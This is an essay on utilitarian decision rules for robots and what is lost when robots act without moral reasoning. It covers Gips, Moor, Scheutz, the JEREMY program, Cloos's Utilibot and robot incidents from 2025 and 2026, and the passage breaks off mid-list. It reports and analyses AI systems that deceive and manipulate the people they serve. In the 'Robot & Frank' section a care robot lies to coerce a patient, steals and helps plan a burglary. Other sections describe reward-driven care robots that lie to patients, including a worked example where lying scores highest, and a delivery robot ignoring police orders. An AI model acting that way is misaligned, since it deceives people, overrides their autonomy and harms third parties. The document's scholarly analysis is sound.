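# Utilitarian decision rules for robots and the social cost of leaving out moral reasoning

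## What is act utilitarianism, and what would it mean for a robot to follow it?

Act utilitarianism is the moral theory that an action is right if no available alternative would produce a greater total of good for everyone affected. Its classic defenders were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in Britain between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries and had people and governments in mind. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have asked whether a robot could follow it too. Before each action, such a robot would list its options, predict how each would affect everyone, add up the good, subtract the bad, and choose the option with the highest result.

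Act utilitarianism has received a large share of the attention in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave ethically. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 49 papers describing 48 such machines and found that nearly all those that judge actions by their consequences use act utilitarianism. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, found that computing researchers discuss utilitarianism much more than principles such as "do no harm". Woodgate and Ajmeri suspect this is partly because utilitarianism is so well known.

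### The theory in Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick

Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), started from pleasure and pain. An action conforms to his "principle of utility" when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than it tends to reduce it. He defined the community's interest as the sum of its members' interests. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), wrote that actions are right in proportion to how much they tend to promote happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Sidgwick came closest to the modern definition in *Methods of Ethics* (1907 edition), where he wrote that the objectively right conduct in any given circumstances is whatever will produce the most happiness on the whole, counting everyone it affects.

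The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classical act utilitarianism into eleven claims, three of which matter most to someone designing a robot.

For a classical utilitarian, only consequences count. Suppose a man promised last week to help a friend move house. On this view, the promise itself gives him no reason to turn up today, but he has a reason to go because he can still prevent the distress his friend would feel if he stayed away.

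Everyone's good also counts equally. Sidgwick quotes Bentham's formula, "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one", and Mill wanted the agent to be as impartial between himself and others as a benevolent spectator. Sidgwick counted every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including animals. He also counted people not yet born, and let their interests weigh less only because our effects on them are less certain.

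An act utilitarian chooses the action that produces the highest total happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory's common summary, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", is misleading. Suppose an action gives ten people one unit of happiness each and takes fifteen units from an eleventh. It benefits the greatest number, but an act utilitarian rejects it because the total ends up five units lower than if nothing were done. If the eleventh person loses only five units, the total rises by five, and the act utilitarian has to accept the action unless a better one is available. When two actions tie for the highest total, both are right on the definition above. Sidgwick thought apparent ties would be fairly common because real estimates are so rough, and he favoured breaking them by choosing the more equal distribution.

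A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. An egoist, for instance, agrees that only consequences matter and that the best total should be chosen, but counts only his own good. Sidgwick found the difference between egoism and utilitarianism so "obvious and glaring" that he thought the puzzle was how anyone had confused them. A very similar confusion has since appeared in artificial intelligence.

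### Rules, duties and a lie on the subway

Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of a woman who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers on the subway. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, judge actions by their consequences, so they approve because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. Deontologists, who judge actions by whether they fit certain duties or rules, approve because there is a duty to help people in distress.

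Everybody agrees about the case so far, so it is a poor test. It becomes a better one if the woman can stop the harassment only by lying. She calls out that the police are waiting at the next station, and the teenagers leave. An act utilitarian still judges this particular lie by its consequences. The lie spares the man a good deal of fear and does the teenagers very little harm, so it was right if no honest alternative would have done as well.

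Rule utilitarianism holds that an action is right if it follows the rules whose general adoption would produce the most good. *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the broader family of theories, which select rules solely by how good their consequences are and then use those rules to determine which acts are wrong. To judge a lie, a rule utilitarian compares possible rules about lying. If "never lie, except to protect someone from harm" would do the most good, the woman acted rightly. But people might stretch that exception until nobody believed anybody. If the plain rule against lying would do more good for that reason, her lie was wrong, even though it did more good than the truth would have done. Mill may have been a rule utilitarian rather than an act utilitarian, though the same encyclopedia describes this as controversial.

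A deontologist may reach the same verdict for a different reason. A deontological constraint is a duty that forbids a kind of action even when doing it would produce more good. If there is a constraint against deceiving people, the lie is wrong because it deceives, and we can show this without examining the effects of honesty. Many deontologists are less strict and follow the philosopher W. D. Ross in treating duties as *prima facie*, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. On this view, the duty to protect the old man might well override the duty not to deceive.

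Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a rule-utilitarian machine and a deontological one can be hard to tell apart, since both might apply the same list of rules. They differ in what justifies the rules. The rule utilitarian bases them on facts about human welfare and would have to rewrite the list if those facts changed.

### What the total is a total of

Any such sum needs a unit of value. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has for what it brings about. Money is the standard example of instrumental value. Mill held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, and that everything else people want is desirable either for the pleasure it contains or as a means to more pleasure or less pain.

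Many consequentialists think this list is too short. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people every experience they could want, including experiences of friendship, prizes and success, though none of it would be real. If pleasure were the only good, refusing to plug in would be irrational, but many people would refuse and they do not seem irrational. Hedonists have replies (one is that being pleased *that* a daughter got good grades requires her to have got them), but other consequentialists have added to the list. G. E. Moore counted beauty and knowledge alongside pleasure, and later writers have added freedom, friendship and fairness. Which of these a robot should treat as intrinsically good is a large, separate question.

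The choice makes a practical difference to the woman on the subway. For a hedonist, a lie is bad only through its effects on people's feelings, so a harmless lie that nobody discovers may not be bad at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a consequentialist who holds that false belief is bad in itself must count every successful deception as bad to some degree. Mill was a hedonist, but he still judged lying very harmful because even small departures from the truth weaken the general trust on which most human happiness depends. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from a dangerously ill person when the news would do great harm and only a denial will keep it from him.

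### Actual and expected utility

Modern writers use *utility* for a number that measures how good an outcome is, which here means how good it is for everyone affected. But agents choose before they know the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager trying to get home. The bus crashes in a freak accident, killing him. If we judge actions by their actual consequences, Alice did the wrong thing. Some utilitarians accept that and call it blameless wrongdoing. Others judge an action by the consequences that were likely or foreseeable when the agent chose it.

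Expected utility makes this second approach precise. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. With some invented numbers for Alice, let a safe return home be worth 50 and a fatal crash −10,000, with a crash probability of 1 in 10,000. Buying the ticket then has an expected utility of 0.9999 × 50 + 0.0001 × (−10,000), or about 49. If refusing means a certain bad night on the street, worth −20, she should buy the ticket. The actual utility of her choice was −10,000, and the choice was still the better bet. Sidgwick had already described something close to this without the notation: compare the pleasures and pains that each alternative will probably bring, and adopt the one that seems likely to lead to the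 greatest happiness.

The formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a boy feeds his little sister rotten meat because he doesn't know it could make her sick. Based on the probabilities he assigned, the expected utility of feeding her was acceptable. A robot with a poor model of the world can likewise maximise expected utility without error, by its own estimates, and still do a lot of damage.

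A robot could follow act utilitarianism in two ways. It could calculate total utility before each decision, or it could run on habits and rules that its designers chose because they lead to the best totals. People who talk about a utilitarian robot nearly always mean the first kind. But Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should do this calculation before every decision. Most utilitarians offer total utility as the criterion of a right action and leave open which decision procedure will best meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where shots obey the laws of physics although no golfer works out the forces first.

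### Gips's robot

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, gave an early description of that robot in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, which began as a workshop talk in 1991. He opened with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Gips dismissed them as laws for slaves. He wanted robots that behave "more like equals, more like ethical people", so he went through the main ethical theories and asked what it would take to program each one.

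A consequentialist robot, he wrote, could have four things: a way to describe the situation in the world, a way to generate possible actions, a means of predicting the situation each action would lead to, and a method of evaluating situations for their goodness. He thought the prediction extremely difficult, but he placed the ethics in the evaluation. Its general form is

Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or other good of person *i* (it is not a probability) and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else some positive weight. The utilitarian weights are all equal. A designer worried about justice could give more weight to people who are badly off, and Gips suspected that most people in fact give more to those they know well. The designer must also decide who gets a term in the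 sum at all, and his list of doubtful cases runs from fetuses to whales to robots.

Gips said the utilitarian version looks the most scientific but has "a tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict people's well-being in numbers that can be added or even compared. He thought a deontological system offered more hope, and pointed to the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". He admitted, though, that conflicts between the rules would be hard to program.

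Gips saw one way in which utilitarianism might suit machines better than people. Taken seriously, it applies to every moment of the day, so someone about to buy a cinema ticket ought to send the money to a charity that inoculates newborns instead. Few humans could live like that, but a robot could, and a government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands of these "moral saints" and release them into the world. Gips also wondered whether we would like the consequences, and suggested that an ethical robot might serve best as an adviser.

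### Why a maximiser need not be a utilitarian

Game theorists and many AI researchers call an agent rational if it selects the actions that maximise its expected utility. This is the same formula as before, but U has a different meaning, so a robot that follows it need not be a utilitarian. In Bentham's theory U covers the good of everyone, while in game theory it covers whatever the agent prefers, which means a perfectly selfish agent can be perfectly rational. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) calls utilitarianism the foundation of this notion of rationality, but also explains that utility here represents "the individual agent's preference" and often stands for individual reward.

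A robot's reward is the number its designers build or train it to maximise, and it need not measure anyone's good, including the robot's own. In Gips's terms, a standard robot is not even an egoist, because its calculation contains no pᵢ, the term for an individual's good.

A hypothetical care robot looks after a patient at home and gets one point of reward for each dose of medicine he swallows. If he hesitates one morning, and a lie about the medicine would make him more likely to swallow it, lying has the higher expected reward, so the robot will lie if it can. An act-utilitarian robot might lie too, but it would first have to weigh the medicine's effect on his health, how he would feel if he found out about the lie, and what would happen to other patients if people stopped believing care robots.

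A designer can make the reward equal to the total good of everyone affected, if she can find a way to measure it. Burton and colleagues note that a utility function can represent much more sophisticated preferences than individual reward. The robot would then be a utilitarian because of what its designer put into U, not because it maximises U.

### Moor's kinds of ethical machine

A care robot that counts doses has ethical effects even though it has no ethics built into it. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of agent. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are cash machines, which must pay out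 the right amount, and devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Still, the scheme classifies the care robot well enough. With its one point per dose, the robot is an ethical impact agent. If the engineers add a hard limit on how much medicine it may give out in a day, it also becomes an implicit ethical agent. It becomes an explicit ethical agent only when its program represents the patient's health, or his interest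 in knowing the truth, and that representation can change what the robot does.

Moor described the difference as one between acting *from* ethical principles and merely acting *according to* them. A robot that calculates everyone's good before it moves acts from act utilitarianism. One that follows a table of responses, which its designers worked out in advance to give the best totals, acts at most according to it, and has no way to work out an answer in a situation they never thought of. This is one reason to agree with Moor that stopping at implicit ethics means being "content with too little". He did not think a robot needs consciousness to go further, pointing out that a chess program plays well without it because it gets the right information and processes it well. He thought a lack of common sense was the more serious obstacle, since computers cope badly with open and unpredictable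 surroundings, and he expected explicit ethical robots to do well enough at first only in a limited set of situations.

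## What does society lose when robots decide without moral reasoning?

A robot reasons morally if it represents moral considerations and they affect what it does. An *amoral robot* does not do this and only pursues its task or reward. One argument for giving robots moral reasoning is that leaving it out does harm of its own, both to the people nearest the robot and to social values. Social values are the things a society considers worth protecting, such as honesty, trust, fairness and autonomy.

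### Robot & Frank

Burton and colleagues offer computer science teachers a case study based on the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*. Frank is a retired jewel thief with dementia, and his children get him a care robot so he can stay in his own home. The robot puts Frank's health above everything else.

Frank says he would rather die eating cheeseburgers than live off steamed cauliflower. The robot answers that if he does, it will have failed and its memory will be wiped. Frank gives in and goes for his walk. Later the robot admits that it doesn't care about its memory and "only said that to coerce you". The lie damages honesty, and also Frank's autonomy, because he gave up his own choice to prevent something the robot didn't mind.

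In a shop, Frank pockets a small sculpture and puts it back when a woman there challenges him. The robot then takes it for him. When Frank asks whether it knows what stealing is, it recites a correct definition, says it has no thoughts on the matter, and asks if he would like dessert. The theft deprives the shop of its property and weakens the general trust that people will leave each other's things alone. Burton and colleagues explain this harm in rule-consequentialist terms: where people respect property, everyone spends less on guarding it and covering losses. The scene also shows that moral knowledge differs from moral reasoning, since the robot can define theft but the definition has no effect on what it does.

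The robot then helps Frank rob his rich neighbours, because planning a jewel heist is a long-term project that will keep him mentally engaged and physically active. It even repeats his old excuse that nobody gets hurt except the insurance companies. The neighbours lose their jewels and some of their security at home, and it is unfair to harm them for the sake of somebody else's health programme. Burton and colleagues think the robot does even its own narrow job badly, because it protects Frank's body but harms his "moral well-being".

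A screenwriter made all this up, so it isn't evidence about real robots. But the design mistake is believable, because most families would approve of a care robot that put the patient's health first. An act-utilitarian robot in the same house would also have had to weigh the interests of the shopkeeper and the neighbours. It could have helped with the burglary only if no alternative did more good overall, though it might still have told the lie about its memory.

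### Kuipers on trust

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, one of Burton's co-authors, thinks the damage spreads well beyond the immediate victims. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), he observes that societies gain resources through cooperation, for instance by dividing labour and sharing expenses. People cooperate only if they trust each other, and trusting someone means accepting that he could take advantage of you. On this account, societies have moral norms to discourage people from exploiting that trust.

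In *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) uses driving as his simplest example of how shared rules benefit everyone. If everyone could drive anywhere on the road, we would all have to go slowly and would still crash. Once nearly everyone keeps to the right, travel is faster and safer for all. Kuipers applies the same reasoning to the rules against killing, stealing and lying, and describes the result as a kind of rule utilitarianism. Without these rules, people would have to spend their resources protecting themselves.

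Kuipers argues that a robot that maximises its own expected reward will exploit other people's vulnerability whenever doing so increases that reward. Others then stop trusting it, and cooperation ends. If everyone behaves this way, even the exploiters lose what they hoped to gain.

The public goods game shows the mechanism in numbers. Suppose four players hold 10 units each. Each decides how much to put into a common pot, the organiser doubles the pot, and the four share it equally whether or not they contributed. If each player gives either everything or nothing, these are some of the possible results:

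| Who contributes | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 | – | 80 |
| Three | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| One | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Nobody | – | 10 | 40 |

Every unit in the pot becomes two, which the four players split equally, so a contributor loses half of what he puts in, whatever the others do. A player who cares only about his own holdings will therefore contribute nothing, and four such players end with 10 each when they could have had 20. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only his own choice.

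A player who maximises the group's total makes the opposite decision and contributes, because each unit he gives up creates two. He does so even if the other three withhold, because the group's total then rises from 40 to 50, although his own total drops to 5. The game is therefore an argument against selfish maximising, but not against act utilitarianism. Kuipers thinks a utility function that covers everyone's welfare is hard to implement, and in *AI and Society* (2023) he still describes it as "seldom done" within game theory.

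The game also doesn't show that a cooperative robot has to reason morally. A robot with a fixed rule to contribute would do exactly as well as the utilitarian robot, without knowing why it should contribute. Kuipers says that robots can follow social norms without being true moral agents, but he thinks they will have to learn from experience because simple rules only roughly fit the situations they will face.

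A robot can play selfishly on behalf of whoever its reward favours, even though it has no use for the 10 units itself. Frank's robot acts for Frank's benefit and treats everyone else much as a selfish player treats the other three players.

People often do better in these games than the theory predicts. Kuipers notes that they tend to trust the other players not to exploit them, and are often right. A robot that maximises its own reward would find plenty of trusting partners at first. But Kuipers (2022) warns in *Trust and Cooperation* that widespread use of decision models that exploit such partners could erode trust across society. This is a theoretical prediction. Researchers have simulated amoral agents, but lost trust is difficult to measure.

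### Scheutz on harm that robots fail to notice

A robot can also do harm without exploiting anybody. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, imagines a cat jumping onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum starts, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. In another of his examples, a warehouse worker tries to dash past a delivery robot. Its obstacle-avoidance system detects him and stops the robot abruptly, which causes him to run into it. Scheutz calls such cases hypothetical but "not unlikely", and notes that the robots would not detect the harm and so could not learn from it.

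Scheutz argues that designers build in precautions only for the situations they foresee, and that others will keep arising. Any ordinary situation can turn into one where somebody gets hurt, and robots at the time he wrote could not detect when this happened. He concludes that such robots will harm people despite the usual safety measures. He calls a ban on autonomous robots unrealistic, and argues that the only other way to minimise the harm is to build robots that can recognise morally charged situations and resolve them as people do.

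He considers whether patching a robot's program would be enough. Suppose the program makes the robot do something wrong in a particular situation. The engineers add a list of forbidden actions, and now the robot sometimes does nothing, which can also be wrong. They forbid inaction too, and have the robot choose the best remaining action. Then it faces a situation in which every option is forbidden. If it falls back on its highest-utility action, it may commit the worst wrong available, because its utility function doesn't include how serious each wrong is. The engineers could add moral costs to the function, but they would have to decide how these combine with ordinary costs. Otherwise a robot that finds a badly wounded person might call for help and wait, because carrying him to hospital would use too much energy.

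Scheutz's best example is a care robot looking after a patient who can barely move. The robot must keep her pain low and consult a remote supervisor before giving her any medicine. She is in excruciating pain and asks for medication that the robot knows would be harmless, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the connection is down. A human carer might weigh how bad the pain was, break the rule and justify it to the supervisor afterwards. Scheutz argues that a robot would need explicit representations of duties, norms and values to do this, which would make it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

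Scheutz's point about unforeseen situations is hard to deny, but his remedy is less certain. A pressure sensor might have saved the cat, and a robot cannot reason morally about a cat it hasn't noticed. Scheutz also concedes that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of, so engineers cannot yet specify what he calls the "only way" to minimise harm.

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

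In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject every reason they found for building an artificial moral agent, which they define as a robot that reasons about moral questions beyond safety without a person's real-time input. They argue that better safety engineering and limits on where robots work would be enough, and they want a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

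*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who often disagreed with each other. One of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, thought the moratorium was premature because explicit ethical agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that lawn mowers and lifts can injure people too, and that engineers respond with guards and door sensors. People also keep dangerous machines out of certain places, such as chainsaws out of daycare centres. If the aim is to prevent injuries, they say, makers should call the robot "safe" rather than "moral". The word "moral" encourages users to believe that the machine cares about them.

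Fabio Fossa responds with the example of a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating, but her robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot is perfectly safe, yet many people would still think it was doing something wrong. The care robot that earns a point per dose raises a similar problem, because a daily limit on medicine prevents an overdose but not the lie.

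A designer who has heard Fossa's example can add a rule that stops the robot when a competent patient refuses. Designers could handle many of the examples in this debate the same way once somebody has thought of them. It is harder to predict how many situations a robot will encounter that nobody thought of, which depends largely on where it works.

Some machine ethicists argue that complex robots will be too unpredictable for their designers to program every response in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we can restrict where such robots operate. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this endangers no one because it only plays Go.

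Alejandro Rosas largely agrees about narrow machines. He thinks cash machines and the healthcare robots of the time could follow rules whose moral basis only their programmers understood, but that robots would need their own moral reasoning once they could learn about any subject and move around freely. Erica Neely doubts that people will refrain from building such machines. Winfield rejects the argument from complexity altogether, arguing that every robot is somewhat unpredictable among people.

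Robots will certainly enter hospitals and homes, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that this doesn't make moral reasoning in robots inevitable, because a robot can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason ethically. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision. They also question how far Scheutz's argument extends. If every device that might harm its user needs moral reasoning, then industrial robots need it, and if harm includes the misuse of personal data, so does a kettle that collects such data.

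Fossa objects that Corti proves little because a person still does the job. A fully automatic emergency service would take over all of the operator's work, including the moral part. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson say they never claimed that machines must take over every moral decision, and they would keep people in charge where the ethics is disputed. Winfield sides with the critics and denies that explicit ethical agents are inevitable.

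Moral reasoning might help prevent misuse. Frank's robot, for example, might have refused to help with the burglary if it could judge his requests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that such a robot would restrict people's freedom, and that the right thing to do is often unclear. They imagine a car that won't start because its driver has been drinking, even though she needs it to escape a violent partner. They also ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine.

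Neely agrees that misuse is "a pretty bad reason" for building moral agents, since people can misuse almost anything. She thinks a robot that someone has accepted to protect his health should probably refuse to bring him wine, while one that merely fetches and carries for him should bring it. In palliative care, the pleasure might matter more than the harm. Care involves many such considerations, so she thinks a care robot may well need to weigh them itself. The strongest case for moral reasoning in robots therefore concerns a particular job, and the general reasons that van Wynsberghe and Robbins attack do little to support it.

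Winfield warns that moral agents carry their own risk of misuse. He and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than a line of code.

**Trust, better morals and self-knowledge.** The remaining reasons are more speculative. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question the claim that moral agents would win public trust, asking whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. They recommend openness, codes of conduct and certification. Winfield also doubts the claim, which he says nobody has properly tested in the field. He would prefer robots that can explain what they just did.

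Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that we would need an agreed standard to judge whether a robot reasons about morality better than we do, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Rosas thinks human rights already supply a minimal standard. Poulsen compares the fear of losing moral skill to Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin people's memories. Winfield says the existing prototypes are in no sense better at moral reasoning than humans.

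Some researchers hope that building moral machines will teach us about human morality. Critics reply that emotion and circumstance shape people's moral judgements more than ethical theories do. Winfield defends his simple experiments as a way to test ideas that are hard to test on people. This is a reason to build such robots in a laboratory, but not a reason to sell them.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

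There appears to be no clearly documented case from these two years in which a deployed robot hurt someone because it lacked moral reasoning, though several incidents come close.

The most serious incident happened in Tallinn. According to DCNews' *Un robot de livrări a provocat un accident de autobuz*, a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies entered a junction against a red light and forced a bus driver to swerve. Standing passengers fell, and nine people were injured. The bus also hit the robot, which then drove on. Starship opened an internal inquiry. Running a red light looks like an ordinary safety failure. Leaving the scene is nearer to what Scheutz had in mind, since we would expect a human driver to stop and help, but there is no report that this made anyone's injuries worse.

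In Chandler, Arizona, a DoorDash delivery robot drove into a police SWAT operation in June 2026 despite officers' warnings to turn back. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) mentions no injuries. DoorDash said its robot had "stopped and waited safely". That may be true, but the police wanted it to leave.

A humanoid robot in Macau frightened an elderly woman in March 2026 by standing behind her while she looked at her phone. The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026) reports that she went to hospital as a precaution. The robot's operator said it had been waiting for her to move. The incident is similar to the one with the vacuum cleaner and the cat, except that a person was partly supervising the robot remotely.

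Human misuse may explain a case in Cologne, where police are investigating a robot that touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks in October 2026. The police do not yet know whether two young men were steering the robot, according to 24 Kanal's *В Германии робот подозревается в домогательствах к 16-летней девушке* (2026).

Delivery robots have had simpler safety failures in Chicago, where two smashed the glass of bus shelters within days of each other in March 2026. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports no injuries. In February, a city alderman had already proposed banning delivery robots from his ward. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* (2026) reports that more than 80% of local residents surveyed opposed the robots, and that at least 3,600 people had signed a petition to ban them from the city's pavements. A ban in one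 ward is the kind of limit that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, even if Scheutz is right that nobody will prohibit autonomous robots altogether.

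## How would a robot calculate the utility of an action?

Gips described what a consequentialist robot would need but did not specify the numbers. Once a designer supplies them, the robot can calculate an action's utility step by step.

### A care robot and a refused walk

Suppose a care robot looks after a man whose doctor wants him to walk every day, and one morning the man refuses to go. All the numbers in this example are invented.

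The robot first lists its options. It can ask him again and truthfully explain why the walk matters, it can lie and say that his doctor has just phoned to insist, or it can do nothing. Next it predicts each option's outcomes. The honest request has a 0.4 probability of getting him out of the door, and the lie has 0.9. Either will annoy him, and there is a 0.2 probability that he will find out about the lie.

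The robot then has to identify everyone affected. This example counts only the patient to keep the sum short, although the lie might also harm other people by making the public trust care robots less. Finally, the robot scores each effect. The walk adds 10 units, the annoyance subtracts 1, and discovering the lie would subtract 10.

| Action | Walk | Annoyance | Discovery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
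| Ask truthfully | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | −1 | – | 3 |
| Lie | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −1 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The robot chooses the lie. The table adds up the effects separately, while the formula for expected utility sums over complete outcomes, but both give the same answer. For instance, if his finding out doesn't depend on whether he walks, there is a 0.72 probability that he walks and never finds out, an outcome with a utility of 9. Including the other three combinations of walking and finding out, each weighted by its probability, brings the expected utility to 6.

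The robot would still choose the lie even if the numbers were quite far off. Honesty would score higher only if the probability of discovery rose above 0.5, the penalty for discovery rose above 25, or the lie's chance of success fell below 0.6. The result also depends on which options the robot lists. An honest approach, perhaps an offer to walk to his favourite café, would score higher than the lie if it worked more than seven times in ten, but the robot cannot choose an option it hasn't listed.

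### JEREMY

An early program for this kind of sum left most of the work to its user. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, which follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version of the theory that counts only pleasure and displeasure. The full algorithm needs three numbers for each person and each action:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

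Intensity runs from 2 to −2, duration might be measured in days, and the sum covers everyone affected. JEREMY leaves out duration for simplicity. The user describes an action, names a person it affects, and estimates how pleasant the result would be for that person and how likely that result is. The program turns "very pleasurable" into 2, "somewhat pleasurable" into 1, and so on down to −2 for "very displeasurable". The three levels of likelihood become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or all the tied actions if there is more than one.

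Leaving out duration can change the answer. Suppose three teenagers are harassing the man on the subway. If the woman keeps quiet, he is very likely to have a very unpleasant journey, which scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Each teenager is very likely to be somewhat amused, which scores 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the three of them. The total is +0.8. If she lies about the police, all the signs reverse and the total is −0.8, so JEREMY would recommend that she keep quiet. With two teenagers, the options would tie. The man's fear might last for days and the teenagers' amusement for minutes, so the full formula would probably favour the lie. A wider scale could also favour it, since on this one a man's terror can never count for more than twice another person's mild amusement.

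Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than people do. It would do the arithmetic strictly where people only estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action. JEREMY itself guarantees only the arithmetic, because its user decides which actions and people to enter and can forget a neighbour or exaggerate his own pleasure.

The team gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism for a different reason. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical, and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought this theory could meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because it can allow violating one person's rights when doing so produces the highest total utility. This objection applies even if every number in the calculation is correct.

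Anderson and colleagues turned instead to Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties. Ross listed seven, including duties to keep promises, make amends and treat people as they deserve. Two others, doing good and avoiding harm, come from utilitarianism. Ross kept these two separate, and Anderson and colleagues treat avoiding harm as the stronger duty, whereas in JEREMY one unit of pleasure cancels one unit of displeasure. Ross offered only intuition for settling conflicts between duties, so the team had a program learn a method from ethicists' judgements.

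Part of the utilitarian calculation still applies when a robot weighs duties, because the intensity and duration of an effect and the number of people affected determine how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, also credits hedonistic act utilitarianism with showing that a plausible ethical theory can be computed in principle.

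### Cloos's Utilibot

JEREMY had no body or senses, but *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a household robot that would gather its own evidence while it mopped the floor, made tea and cleaned the kitchen. Cloos thought hard-coding safety rules was no long-term solution and wanted a robot that could work out the safest action for its owner whatever it was doing.

In the first version of the Utilibot, utility means physical health. The owner fills in a medical questionnaire and wears a monitor that sends his heart trace, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen to the robot. The robot's decision software, which Cloos called the Wellnet, has four parts.

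Two of them are Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus tables that give the probability of each effect given its causes. The Wellnet's *User Network* models the owner's health, with links such as the one from high blood pressure to stroke. If his heart trace changes in a way typical of strokes and he reports numbness, the network combines this with his medical history to update the probability that he is having a stroke. The *Environment Network* does the same for household dangers, such as the probability of a fall given a wet floor, and marks them on a map of the house. Both networks are dynamic, meaning they repeat the variables for successive moments, so they can predict likely changes.

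The *Decision Network* combines the two and adds the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their outcomes. Cloos's utility scale runs from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for optimal vital signs. A fatal body temperature of 108°F (about 42°C) scores −1,000, and he suggests −800 for a high fever of 104°F (40°C). He argued that the scale isn't arbitrary because the healthy values of vital signs are facts about the human species.

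Such facts may fix the two ends of the scale, but not the points in between. If a treatment for the fever had an 85% risk of killing the patient and would otherwise restore him to perfect health, its expected utility would be 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.85 × (−1,000) = −700. This is higher than the −800 for leaving him with the fever, so the robot would choose the treatment, and few doctors would agree. Cloos meant the −800 only as an illustration, but whatever number a designer uses implies how much risk of death a person should accept to be rid of a fever.

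Mistakes about probabilities can be just as dangerous. Cloos lists aspirin among the robot's "non-threatening" responses to a medical emergency and recommends it for strokes. But bleeding in the brain causes some strokes, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse.

### Markov decision processes

A decision network can find the best single action, but what a robot does now often affects what it can do later. The fourth part of the Wellnet, the planner, therefore treats the problem as a Markov decision process. This is a model of sequential choice with four ingredients:

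- the states the world can be in;
- the actions available to the robot;
- a transition model T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
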